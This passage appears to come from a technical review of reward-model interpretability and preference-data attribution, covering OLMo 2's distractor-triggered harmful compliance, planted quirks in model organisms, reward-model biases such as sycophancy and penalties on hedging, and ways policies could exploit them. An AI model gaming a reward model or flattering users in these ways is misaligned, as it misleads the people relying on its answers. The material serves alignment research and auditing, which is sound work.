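Passing the test shows that the name describes a pattern in the text, but the text contains patterns regardless of what the model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) found that features from language models with random weights can also score highly, and it recommended routine random baselines. In Korznikov and colleagues' comparison, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for naming and the fully trained ones 0.90. For a reward model, a suitable control would be to decompose the pair gradients of a network with random weights. If a "bulleted lists" atom also appears there, its name is weak evidence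 of what the reward model learned.

A feature can have an accurate description and still not be reproducible. One feature that Paulo and Belrose could not match in a second run concerned definite articles and other common words in legal and formal writing. Sorting new examples by its description was 91 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

GPT-5 read only the descriptions of Gerasimov and colleagues' features and could tell the stable ones from the unstable ones with 88 percent accuracy. Descriptions of unstable features more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

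### Planting a component

Researchers can also put a known component into the data and check whether the method finds it. Eldagla and colleagues did this with artificial annotators, and Min and colleagues did it by flipping labels. Researchers could also test a dictionary of pair gradients by flipping labels to favor longer responses and checking for a length atom. They could then compare the result with a dictionary learned from the unaltered data, which may already contain that atom. They should vary the number of flipped pairs, because a method that finds a bias in 10 percent of the pairs may miss it in 0.1 percent.

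How a behavior is planted also matters, because it may be unrealistically easy to find if researchers add it in a separate round of training at the end. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, examines this concern using 54 small models, built with seven training methods and three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The most realistic method, described in a post about the paper, mixes the pairs that teach the quirk into the model's original DPO data. A planted test for preference data should do the same, since the aim is to find one component among many.

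### Why steering isn't enough

If moving a model along a component changes the behavior that the component is expected to affect, the component has a causal effect on the model. Rosser didn't report a control that moves the model along random directions, and such a control can be hard to outperform. When Korznikov and colleagues used autoencoders to edit single facts in a model's activations without changing others, partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

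Even a component that beats the control may have little to do with the training data. For example, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) examines a fault in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After DPO training, the model sometimes complies with a harmful request if the user adds a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit, which Xiao and Aranguri call a distractor. It refuses the request without the distractor, and before DPO it refused in both cases. Xiao and Aranguri also described the same study in a Goodfire company post with the same title, so the two publications don't confirm each other.

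They collected 150 prompts that showed the fault. For each prompt, they took a harmful response from the DPO model and a harmless one from the earlier model. They ran both responses through the earlier model, averaged its layer 20 activations over each, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Their probe is the mean of the 150 differences. Adding twice the probe to the earlier model's activations raised its rate of harmful responses from 0 to 29 percent on prompts with a distractor and had little effect on prompts without one.

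The steered model had never been trained on preference pairs, so it had a direction for this kind of compliance before DPO. Even if the DPO data had taught the model to refuse more often, adding the same vector to the earlier model would have produced 29 percent. The experiment shows that the direction can cause the behavior, but not that the preference data moved the model in that direction.

Whether the data taught the reward model to favour compliance depends on the balance of the pairs. In the five OLMo 2 pairs that the probe ranks highest, the chosen response complies with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. In the five lowest, the choice is reversed. If 1,000 pairs pushed towards compliance and 1,000 pushed equally hard against it, a decomposition could find a compliance atom that is active on all 2,000 pairs and effective for steering, even though the data taught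 no net preference for or against compliance. Adding up the signed coefficients over the training run, as described earlier, would show that the two sets cancel out.

Steering results can also mislead because they depend on the step size. For small steps, the effect is roughly proportional to the step size times the cosine between the component and the direction that controls the behavior. A component with a cosine of 0.25 can therefore have the same effect as that direction if its step is four times as large. Measuring how far training moved the model along the component would be more informative than trying larger steps.

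### Retraining OLMo 2 on edited data

To find the pairs responsible for the fault, Xiao and Aranguri computed the same kind of vector for every preference pair, subtracting the average activation for the rejected response from the average for the chosen one. They then ranked all 378,341 pairs by the cosine between this vector and the probe. The probe therefore acts as a single component chosen in advance.

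They then removed the highest-ranked pairs or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO from the same starting model. To test the result, they sampled 100 responses to each of 120 prompts from real users that combined a harmful request with a distractor. GPT-5-mini judged which responses were harmful and agreed with a human annotator on 90.6 percent of a sample of 500.

For comparison, they also ranked the pairs in two other ways. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other used LESS, a gradient-based method that estimates how much training on a pair would encourage a set of target responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining. With the original data, it was 7.63%.

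| Ranking | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS (gradients) | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs cut the harmful rate by 63 percent, and swapping their labels cut it by 78 percent. The removal result is the more convincing of the two, given the random controls. Removing 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate only to 6.67, so most of the effect of removal depends on which pairs the probe selects. Swapping the labels of 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 4.96, a 35 percent reduction, even though it didn't target the fault.

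Random swaps probably work by weakening DPO as a whole. Each swapped pair offsets a similar pair with its original label, so swapping 8 percent of the labels reduces the net training signal by about 16 percent. Results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fit this explanation. DPO raised the score from 53.8 to 72.5, but only to 68.5 with random swaps, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. Swapping the probe's pairs gave almost the same score, 68.2. The probe's swaps lower the harmful rate by 67 percent compared with random swaps of the same number of labels.

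### How the probe compares with gradients

Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the probe outperforms gradient-based attribution. That is true of the largest interventions, but LESS, a gradient-based method, did better when they removed 3,000 pairs and much better when they swapped 12,000 labels. Their reported error margins, about 0.2 to 0.5 points, measure variation between test prompts, not training runs. The original model and the three with random removals give a rough idea of the variation between runs. Their rates have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so two runs would need to differ by about 2 points to be clearly distinguishable. Only two of the six comparisons between the probe and LESS show a difference that large, and each method wins one.

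Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure local sensitivity, which becomes noisy for pairs less similar to the targets, while activations reflect meaning more broadly. The setup may also have put LESS at a disadvantage. They computed its gradients only for small LoRA matrices, trained on 5 percent of the data, and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. A fuller gradient method might do better, but it would take more compute.

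The probe is clearly cheaper. Ranking all the pairs with it took 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor, or about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the toxicity judge cost $500. These figures don't include finding the 150 prompts, for which Xiao and Aranguri generated and scored about 3.2 million responses. LESS also needs target examples, and they used the same 150 prompts for it, but the toxicity judge needs none.

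The toxicity judge's result also weakens retraining as evidence about the probe as a component. The judge uses no activations or gradients, yet removing its top 3,000 pairs cut the harmful rate by 54 percent. Retraining confirms that a list of pairs contributed to the fault, but several methods can produce a good list. The pairs also differ in tone, length and explicitness, so removing them also removes what they teach about those features. A stricter test would keep all the pairs and remove only the component from their gradients.

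The largest reduction came when Xiao and Aranguri removed every pair involving any of the four language models most over-represented in the top 3,000, out of the twenty that had written the responses. With a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 vectors separately, this cut the harmful rate by 85 percent, to 1.17. But those four models had written about a quarter of all chosen responses, while the four selected by the toxicity judge had written about 8 percent. Xiao and Aranguri report no control that removes four random models, so part of the reduction may come from discarding so much data.

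### Clusters without a chosen behavior

The probe requires someone to already know about the fault. To look for unknown faults, Xiao and Aranguri computed the difference between the two models' responses to each of a random set of user prompts. They calculated the cosine similarity between these differences and those of random preference pairs, then clustered the resulting table to group prompts that resembled the same pairs.

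One cluster linked the DPO model's use of bold headings with preference pairs that favor them, and another linked its longer replies to greetings with pairs that favor longer answers. Two clusters concerned harmful requests. The DPO model complied with the prompts in both, although the pairs favored compliance in one and refusal in the other.

Xiao and Aranguri repeated the clustering on eight random samples and report that the same groups appeared, but they judged this by eye and knew which groups to expect. The paper credits the clustering with finding the distractor behavior, but the company post says that the harmful clusters mixed prompts with and without distractors, and that clustering alone might not have identified the behavior.

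The clusters correspond to real changes in the model. In separate tests, the DPO model used about six bold markers per response, up from one before DPO, and its replies to greetings grew from about 20 to 34 tokens. Each retraining test takes a full DPO run, so Xiao and Aranguri ran them only for the distractor behavior. Nobody has yet shown that the pairs in the other clusters caused the changes they resemble.

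## Do the components match what the trained reward model prefers?

A reward model prefers a feature if adding that feature to a response, and changing nothing else, raises the score. A component found in the training data may not correspond to any such preference. For a given feature, three quantities can differ: how much it varies between paired responses, how far the gradients push the model towards it, and how strongly it affects the trained model's score.

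Suppose the responses in every pair differ by one unit of length and are otherwise the same, and the longer one wins 75 percent of the time. If a linear head gives length the weight w, the average push on w is

0.75 × (1 − s(w)) − 0.25 × s(w) = 0.75 − s(w).

The net push measures how far the model's predictions are from the raters' choices, not how strongly the model prefers length. When w starts at 0, the push towards length is 0.25. The push shrinks as w grows and reaches zero when w is about 1.10, where the model clearly prefers length and gives the longer response a 75 percent chance of winning. When w starts at 2, the push is −0.13, so the same pairs weaken the model's preference for length.

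The table gives four ways in which the three quantities can come apart.

| Situation | Variation in the pairs | Net push | Finished model's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters split evenly on a feature, and the model starts neutral | Large | None | None |
| The starting model already matches the raters' choices | Large | None | Possibly strong |
| The two responses in a pair never differ in the feature | None | None | Whatever the starting model had |
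| They never differ in it, but the model represents it much like a feature that often wins | None | Towards the similar feature | Towards both |

The last case follows from the earlier formula for a small step. Training on a pair changes the score of any response whose gradient overlaps with the pair's, so a model can learn a preference that no pair directly demonstrates.

### Odd preferences in a 2024 model

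An early study, posted on an AI forum in 2024, may have found an example of this. The researchers examined a preference model (another name for a reward model) built on GPT-J, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, and trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six of the model's layers. They used a linear approximation to pick out the 300 features with the largest estimated effects on the score, then removed these features one at a time and measured the real effects.

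Some features that lowered the score activated on web addresses, repeated text or the phrase "I don't know." One response with a made-up web address scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. Other features raised the score when a response contained "Thank you. No problem!" or admitted a mistake. Adding the thanks to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably, and removing four related features canceled the gain for only some wordings.

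The study's author believed, but had not checked, that responses in the dataset said "My pleasure" only after the user had said thank you, and that no response contained both the thanks and the reply. If so, a decomposition of the pair gradients might contain a component for polite replies, but nobody reading it would have predicted that the model would reward a response for containing both.

The penalty on web addresses may have a more ordinary explanation. A commenter counted the addresses in the training pairs and found an imbalance that could have produced the penalty, though many pairs showed the opposite pattern. The study used only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences, and the model was poor at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. Its author expected newer models to have fewer such faults.

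### Contributions and causes

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for studying finished reward models. The library relies on the way transformers, the networks behind most language models, build up their representations. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (an MLP), and each part adds its output to a running vector. Because the head is linear, the score is also a sum:

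score = w · (input embedding) + sum over all parts of w · (output of that part) + constant.

This ignores a final normalization, which rescales the vector before it reaches the head. Each term in the sum is the attribution of one part of the network. Applying the head to the running vector after each layer also shows where in the network a preference appears.

Nadaf tested two eight-billion-parameter reward models, each on about 695 pairs from RewardBench. In Skywork, which has a single head, the score difference between the two responses reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 heads, the halfway point came earlier, at 64 to 78 percent on average, and varied much more between pairs. In each of three categories, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs.

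A part of the model can contribute a lot to the score without the score depending on it, because later layers may compensate if its output changes. Activation patching tests the dependence directly. The researcher runs the model on the rejected response and saves one part's output, then runs it on the chosen response with the saved output swapped in. If the score falls a lot, the chosen response's high score depended on information from that part. The opposite swap tests whether the same information is enough to raise the rejected response's score.

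If attribution predicted the effects of patching, ranking the 64 parts of each network by either measure would give similar orders, and the rank correlation would be close to 1. The table gives the correlations Nadaf found.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31.

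Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, because patching the whole network takes about 30 minutes per pair. Nadaf acknowledges that the negative result therefore rests on six runs, not on the 695 pairs, and attributes the result to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network make up for changes in a late MLP's output.

Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no layer comes after it. Apart from the normalization, swapping its output should change the score by the difference between its contributions to the two responses' scores. An effect near zero suggests that these contributions were nearly equal or that the swap failed. For example, if the swap works position by position and the chosen response is longer, its final token keeps its original activations. The score is computed only from that token, so patching the last MLP would not change it.

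The effect of the first MLP is also suspiciously large, at nearly five times the average score difference of 6.4 on helpfulness pairs. Early layers mostly process individual words, so putting one response's early activations into another probably garbles the text. The experiment is a good reason to check attributions by intervening on the model, but it doesn't settle how reliable they are.

In another test, Nadaf adds a concept direction to the running vector and measures the change in score. With Skywork, the score rose in a straight line for all six concepts, but each slope was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine between the concept direction and the head. We would expect a nearly constant ratio if the direction is added close to the head, where the change in score is a dot product. In that case, the test adds little information beyond the cosine. The concepts are also doubtful, since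 the directions for confidence and hedging both raised the score, even though confidence and hedging are near opposites.

### Different directions, similar scores

A component and a reward head can give similar scores to responses even when they are at right angles, so the angle between them is not a reliable way to compare them. For example, the heads (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.8 if the two features vary independently across responses and the first has three times the standard deviation of the second.

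Eldagla and colleagues found something similar in Skywork, the frozen reward model in their study of annotators. They compared its original head with the direction they had fitted to the preferences annotators share.

| Measure | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between new direction and original head | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| Correlation between their scores | 0.630 | 0.749 |
| Accuracy of original head (%) | 59.0 | 63.6 |
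| Accuracy of new direction (%) | 63.3 | 70.5 |
| Accuracy of new direction without its part along the head (%) | 62.9 | 66.3 |

They conclude that the new direction is distinct from the head, and that removing the part along the head doesn't change its accuracy. This is true for PRISM, but on Community Alignment the removal lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, about 60 percent of the improvement over the original head, although the removed part made up only 0.3 percent of the vector's squared length. Such a small part can matter if responses differ a lot along the head, which is likely in a model trained to separate them in that direction.

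The new direction also changed with the sample of annotators. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted it separately to two halves of the Community Alignment annotators, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92. Comparing scores on the same responses is therefore a safer way to check whether a component matches a reward model's preferences than comparing vectors.

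Naming the directions adds more uncertainty. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models the same instructions for writing contrasting examples of six concepts, then computed a direction from each set. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine of 0.67, but the cosine for repetition was −0.25, even though both sets of examples looked correct. The shared direction's cosines with named concepts were at most 0.08, so Eldagla and colleagues recommend treating these values as specific to the model that wrote the examples.

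This may also explain an apparent contradiction between the two studies, which examined the same Skywork model. Nadaf's direction for agreement had a cosine of 0.34 with the head, while Eldagla and colleagues' direction for sycophancy had a cosine of −0.40. Agreement and sycophancy are different, but a reader could easily take the first result as a warning about flattery and the second as reassurance.

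### Do ArmoRM's labels fit?

ArmoRM avoids the naming problem because its heads have labels from the start. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used the backbone of an existing reward model and fitted 19 linear heads to ratings of qualities such as correctness, verbosity and safety. A small network sets each head's weight based on the prompt. Because most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each head's score.

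In an unreviewed forum post, one researcher audited the heads by measuring how often each scored the preferred response higher. The researcher counted a head as valid if it was right at least 65 percent of the time and passed two statistical checks. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, while 17 passed on RewardBench. The researcher then used HelpSteer2, a dataset with separate ratings for five qualities, to build pairs that differed mainly in one quality. The table gives accuracy in percent.

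| Head | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2, overall preference | HelpSteer2, pairs that differ mainly in this quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9 | 65.2 | 67.0 |
| Correctness | 44.5 | 64.3 | 64.5 |
| Coherence | 46.9 | 63.7 | 67.1 |
| Complexity | 38.0 | 60.5 | 85.7 |
| Verbosity | 39.0 | 57.8 | 95.0 |

The verbosity head recognizes verbosity very well when little else differs. Its low accuracy on HH-RLHF is consistent with this, because even a perfect measure of verbosity would score below 50 percent on any dataset where raters usually preferred the less verbose response. The audit's first test shows which qualities predict the raters' choices, while the targeted pairs test whether the labels are right.

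A correctly labeled head can still overlap with others. The helpfulness and correctness scores had a correlation of 0.94 on HH-RLHF. The weight vectors of all 19 heads were nearly at right angles to each other, so most of the overlap must come from how the backbone represents responses.

Some of the audit's other findings are less reliable. It reports results for heads called "engagement," "relevance" and "harmlessness," but the official list in the model's documentation, *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1*, includes only the five heads in the table and not these three. The audit also treats HelpSteer2 as an independent test, but Wang and colleagues had trained the five heads on its predecessor, HelpSteer, which rates the same five qualities.

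### Shared and individual preferences

A single reward head can also hide preferences that differ between people. If half the users want lists and the other half want paragraphs, their pushes cancel, and the trained model may look neutral although every user has a strong preference. Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, addresses this with the personal deviations described earlier. User u's head is

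V × (shared weights + deviation of user u),

where the columns of V are a few directions that all users share. The method fits everything together with the Bradley-Terry loss and penalizes large shared directions and large deviations separately. Weights can be negative, so users with opposite tastes can share a column. As with the components in Decomposed Reward Models, other sets of columns can give exactly the same predictions, so only the combined directions have a meaning.

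To check the method, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known preferences. For 37 percent of the response pairs, at least two users disagreed about which response was better. In one run, a single direction shared by all users predicted unseen choices with 52 percent accuracy, compared with 91 percent for each user's own direction. On PRISM and Community Alignment, individual directions did not reliably improve predictions.

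On Community Alignment, removing the penalty on deviations didn't help, and neither did keeping only the 37 users with at least 250 pairs. For users the model hadn't seen before, learning a deviation from 5 pairs lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and learning one from 50 pairs lowered it by 0.5. With so few examples, the deviations seem to have mostly fitted noise.

If a test finds no individual preferences, they may be absent or the test may be too weak to detect them. To distinguish these possibilities, Eldagla and colleagues planted a preference in PRISM's response representations. They split users into two groups with opposite preferences along one direction and gave each user 15 pairs. Individual directions reached 88 percent accuracy, compared with 57 percent for a shared direction.

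However, the planted preference was very strong, at half the typical length of a difference vector. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction usually accounts for only about 1/64 of a vector's length, so the planted preference was about 32 times that size. The only other nonzero strength tested was eight times larger. All the users also differed along the same line, which is much easier to learn than many separate tastes. The experiment shows that the method would find a large, simple division in PRISM, but not that it would find a subtle one.

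Sample size matters too. If a user makes 15 choices between responses that differ in one feature, the estimate of how often they prefer that feature has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. So PRISM can't reliably distinguish a user who prefers lists 60 percent of the time from one who is indifferent. Community Alignment has about 135 training pairs for a typical user in the study, which reduces the standard error to about 4 points.

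The null result is therefore informative for Community Alignment but only weak evidence for PRISM. Even on Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found a small but useful individual difference in the preference for lists or paragraphs, so the null result doesn't mean that everyone wants the same thing. Skywork's representations may also have lost some information about individual differences, because the model was originally trained to predict one score for everybody.

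### Editing responses to test explanations

The most direct way to test whether a reward model prefers a feature is to edit a response and score it again. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to suggest which features to test. Given two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, it describes behaviors that might explain the difference. Another language model adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation succeeds if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

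The explainer first learns to imitate GPT-4o's explanations, then trains with DPO on pairs in which the chosen explanation passed both tests and the rejected one did not. The table gives the percentage of explanations that passed both tests for three reward models. The last two rows are for the same explainer, built on a four-billion-parameter model.

| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 | RM-Mistral |
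|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of attributes | 21.1 | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 35.0 | 38.1 |
| RewardExplainer, imitation only | 32.3 | 27.1 | 38.0 |
| RewardExplainer, with feedback | 48.4 | 41.4 | 42.9 |

If every edit raised or lowered the score at random, about 25 percent of explanations would pass both tests. The fixed attributes do no better. Feedback clearly helps the explainer, but more than half of its explanations still fail at least one test.

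An explanation can also pass for the wrong reason. Any change in reward in the right direction counts, however small, and a language model that rewrites a response may make it better or worse in ways unrelated to the named behavior. A control that rewrites the text without changing the behavior would measure this effect. Earlier work on counterfactual rewriting tries to correct for it by rewriting each response twice.

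He and colleagues also combine many local explanations into general descriptions of a reward model, and use some of them to retrain it. They describe RM-Mistral as favoring plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, but they also list a preference for padding among its suspected biases. Both could be true for different prompts, in which case a list of preferred features would be incomplete without the situations in which the model prefers them.

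The same edits could test components from preference data. For a component named "uses bold headings," a researcher could add and remove bold headings in new responses and record how the score changes. Running this test on two checkpoints, one from soon after the new head has learned to rank responses and one from late in training, would show whether the preference grew in between. Comparing that growth with the total push along the component would show how well the decomposition predicts what the reward model learned.

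## Which components make a reward model exploitable, and can they be removed?

A policy can exploit a feature if the reward model scores it highly and the policy can add it without improving the response. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for such features. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, much weaker model built on DeBERTa.

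### Biases in current reward models

For length, Fein and colleagues gave each model a wrong answer to a school math problem (184 words on average) and a correct answer, either the original (171 words) or a padded rewrite (477 words). For overconfidence, they put a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer. For sycophancy, they took questions the reward model got right and had the user suggest a wrong answer. For answer order, they moved the correct option among four positions.

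The table's first two columns of figures show the change in accuracy in percentage points. The last column shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, averaged over four datasets.

| Reward model | Correct answer padded | Correct answer hedged | Sides with a wrong user (%) | Spread across positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63 | 22.3 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43 | 9.8 |
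| Skywork Qwen 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 24 | 5.4 |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58 | 8.3 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 31 | 4.5 |

The old model rewards padding and the four newer ones penalize it. Fein and colleagues think developers overcorrected when they curated their data against length bias. But on RewardBench 2 responses, the same four models' scores rise with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47), so the direction of the bias depends on the data. Padding a finished solution adds nothing (and the small model that wrote the rewrites may have added mistakes), while a longer reply to an open question may contain more of what the user wanted.

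The penalty on hedging is more consistent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the three Skywork models scored a wrong answer higher with hedging than without it in only 2 to 6 percent of cases. A policy trained on these scores would get more reward by sounding certain, whether or not its answer was correct.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. They measured how much more probable a response was under one model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. They didn't control for quality, so the reward models may favor these responses because they are better.

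### Deleting one direction

To remove a bias, Fein and colleagues average the final-layer representations of responses that have the feature, subtract the average for responses that don't, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p. Before the head scores a representation h, they replace it with h − (p · h) p. With a linear head w, the new score is

w · h − (p · h)(w · p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h,

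so deleting a direction from the representations is the same as deleting it from the head.

This cut the average accuracy penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero. On padded answers, the Allen Institute model's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 75.5 percent, but Skywork Llama 8B gained only 2 points, which was not significant. Results for answer order barely changed for the two larger Skywork models.

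Fein and colleagues deleted several directions together, which lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. But accuracy doesn't measure the size of the margin between chosen and rejected responses. In one Skywork model, deleting the hedging direction reduced the average margin from 20.2 to 5.2 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Policy training weighs reward against β times the distance from the reference model, so dividing every reward by four has the same effect as multiplying β by four. A policy trained on the edited scores might hack less just because it stays closer to the reference model.

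The edit did not cleanly remove sycophancy. On one set of tasks, it reduced how often Skywork Qwen 8B favored a user's wrong answer from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed the model's own mistakes from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user shares a direction with useful signals. The drop in fixed mistakes is weak evidence for this, because any model that stops using the user's suggestions also loses the benefit of the correct ones. A better sign of a problem is that the edit increased how often the Allen Institute model favored users' wrong answers on math problems, from 75.6 to 88.7 percent.

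Such failures may occur partly because the edit comes too late in the network. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found that neurons in early layers carry most of the bias signals. By the last layer, the network may have mixed these signals with other information.

The method also requires someone to name the bias first. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a search in which an AI model proposes possible flaws and tests whether the reward model favors them. The search was also tested on biases planted on purpose, which gives some idea of how many it misses.

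### Reweighting the training pairs

Patterning changes the training data instead of the finished model, and it doesn't need a direction for the bias. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) describe the bias using losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark in which each correct and incorrect response comes in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct response has the richer style on the Easy split, the incorrect one does on the Hard split, and the styles match on the Normal split. A reward model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

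They began with an ordinary reward model, Gemma 2 9B trained on about 75,000 preference pairs from a public Skywork dataset. From its final parameters, they took many small, noisy training steps, with a pull back towards the start. This gives a cloud of slightly different reward models that fit the data about equally well. For each one, they recorded the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. The susceptibility of split i to pair j is

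χ(i,j) = −covariance of (loss on split i) and (loss on pair j − average training loss),

taken over the cloud. If the models that do better on a pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, χ is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

Next, they chose a target, (2, −1, −2), which asks for a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard. With three splits and 75,000 pairs, countless weightings would produce the same predicted shift. The pseudo-inverse of the matrix, χ⁺, selects the one that changes the weights least:

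weight of pair j = 1 + α × (χ⁺ × target)(j),

where α sets the strength. Finally, they retrained the model from the beginning on the weighted pairs. About 5 percent of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs they swapped the labels and used the weight's absolute value.

A second version used fifteen losses, one for each split in each of five domains. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five training runs.

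| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterning, three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterning, fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

Training with three losses shrank the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy from 45 points to 17, so the model relies much less on style. Normal accuracy, which measures how well the model recognizes correct answers when style gives no clue, fell slightly. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent in chat but stayed near 29 percent in code.

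Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test. They compare their 14.2-point gain on Hard with gains of up to 13.2 points for SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features found by a sparse autoencoder and needs no training. Computing the susceptibilities, which is only part of patterning, took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs.

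Other models can reuse the weights, which spreads the work of computing them. The weights computed on Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model, but only 2.8 (±1.6) for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's smaller gain suggests that the weights depend on the model they were computed on as well as the data.

### Tracing a side effect to 2,112 pairs

The three-loss version reduced easy accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 percent in one domain, which tests whether the reward model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues looked for training pairs that might be responsible and found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset.

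When they reset these weights to 1 and retrained, the 44-point drop shrank to 13 points, while the improvement on Hard and the decline on RewardBench 2 barely changed. Per-pair weights made it possible to adjust a small, recognizable group of pairs that controlled a specific behavior. Movva and colleagues saw a similar effect when they relabeled refusals.

Label swapping may have made the damage worse. Patterning gave negative weights to 27 percent of these pairs, about 580, and implemented those weights by swapping the labels, so retraining taught the model to prefer the refusal. A true negative weight would reverse the gradient without changing its size, but swapping the labels also changes the error weight. If the model ranks a pair correctly by a margin of 3, swapping makes the gradient about 20 times as large. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that swapping is a heuristic that rescales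 the gradient in this way.

They also point out that the weights go far beyond the small changes for which the theory holds. The requested shifts in loss are about as large as the losses themselves. The theory therefore suggests a direction for the reweighting, but retraining is needed to test whether it works.

### Susceptibilities and gradients

A susceptibility is closely related to a product of gradients. If each loss is roughly linear across the cloud of models, then

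χ(i,j) ≈ −(gradient of split i's loss)ᵀ C (gradient of pair j's loss − average gradient),

where C is the covariance of the parameters in the cloud. The cloud spreads widely in flat directions and narrowly in steep ones, so C plays the part of the inverse curvature in an influence function, and the pull back to the start acts as damping. A column of the matrix is therefore close to a list of influence scores like those that Min and colleagues computed, with one score per split.

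The method works from losses directly, without EK-FAC's curvature approximations, but it reduces each pair's gradient to three or fifteen numbers. Two pairs that teach unrelated things look identical if they affect the splits equally, so decomposing this matrix can't reveal a component that the benchmark doesn't measure. Decomposing a matrix of pair gradients could reveal such a component, although it wouldn't show which components are harmful.

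In one part of the Skywork data, the chosen responses come from a chat model and the rejected ones from a model without chat training, so the labels are probably sound. These pairs mostly lower the loss on all three splits, but they lower it most on Easy, and the fifteen-loss version reduced their weights. Giving useful data less weight may explain part of that version's 4.3-point drop on RewardBench 2.

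### Editing the head along hacking directions

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) deletes several directions at once, chosen using the reward model's mistakes. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a hacked one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, a language model rewrote the good response at nearly the same length but with one fault, such as fake authority, a missing step in the reasoning or the removal of appropriate caveats. A three-billion-parameter reward model preferred the good response in only 21 percent of those pairs, which fits the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues measured.

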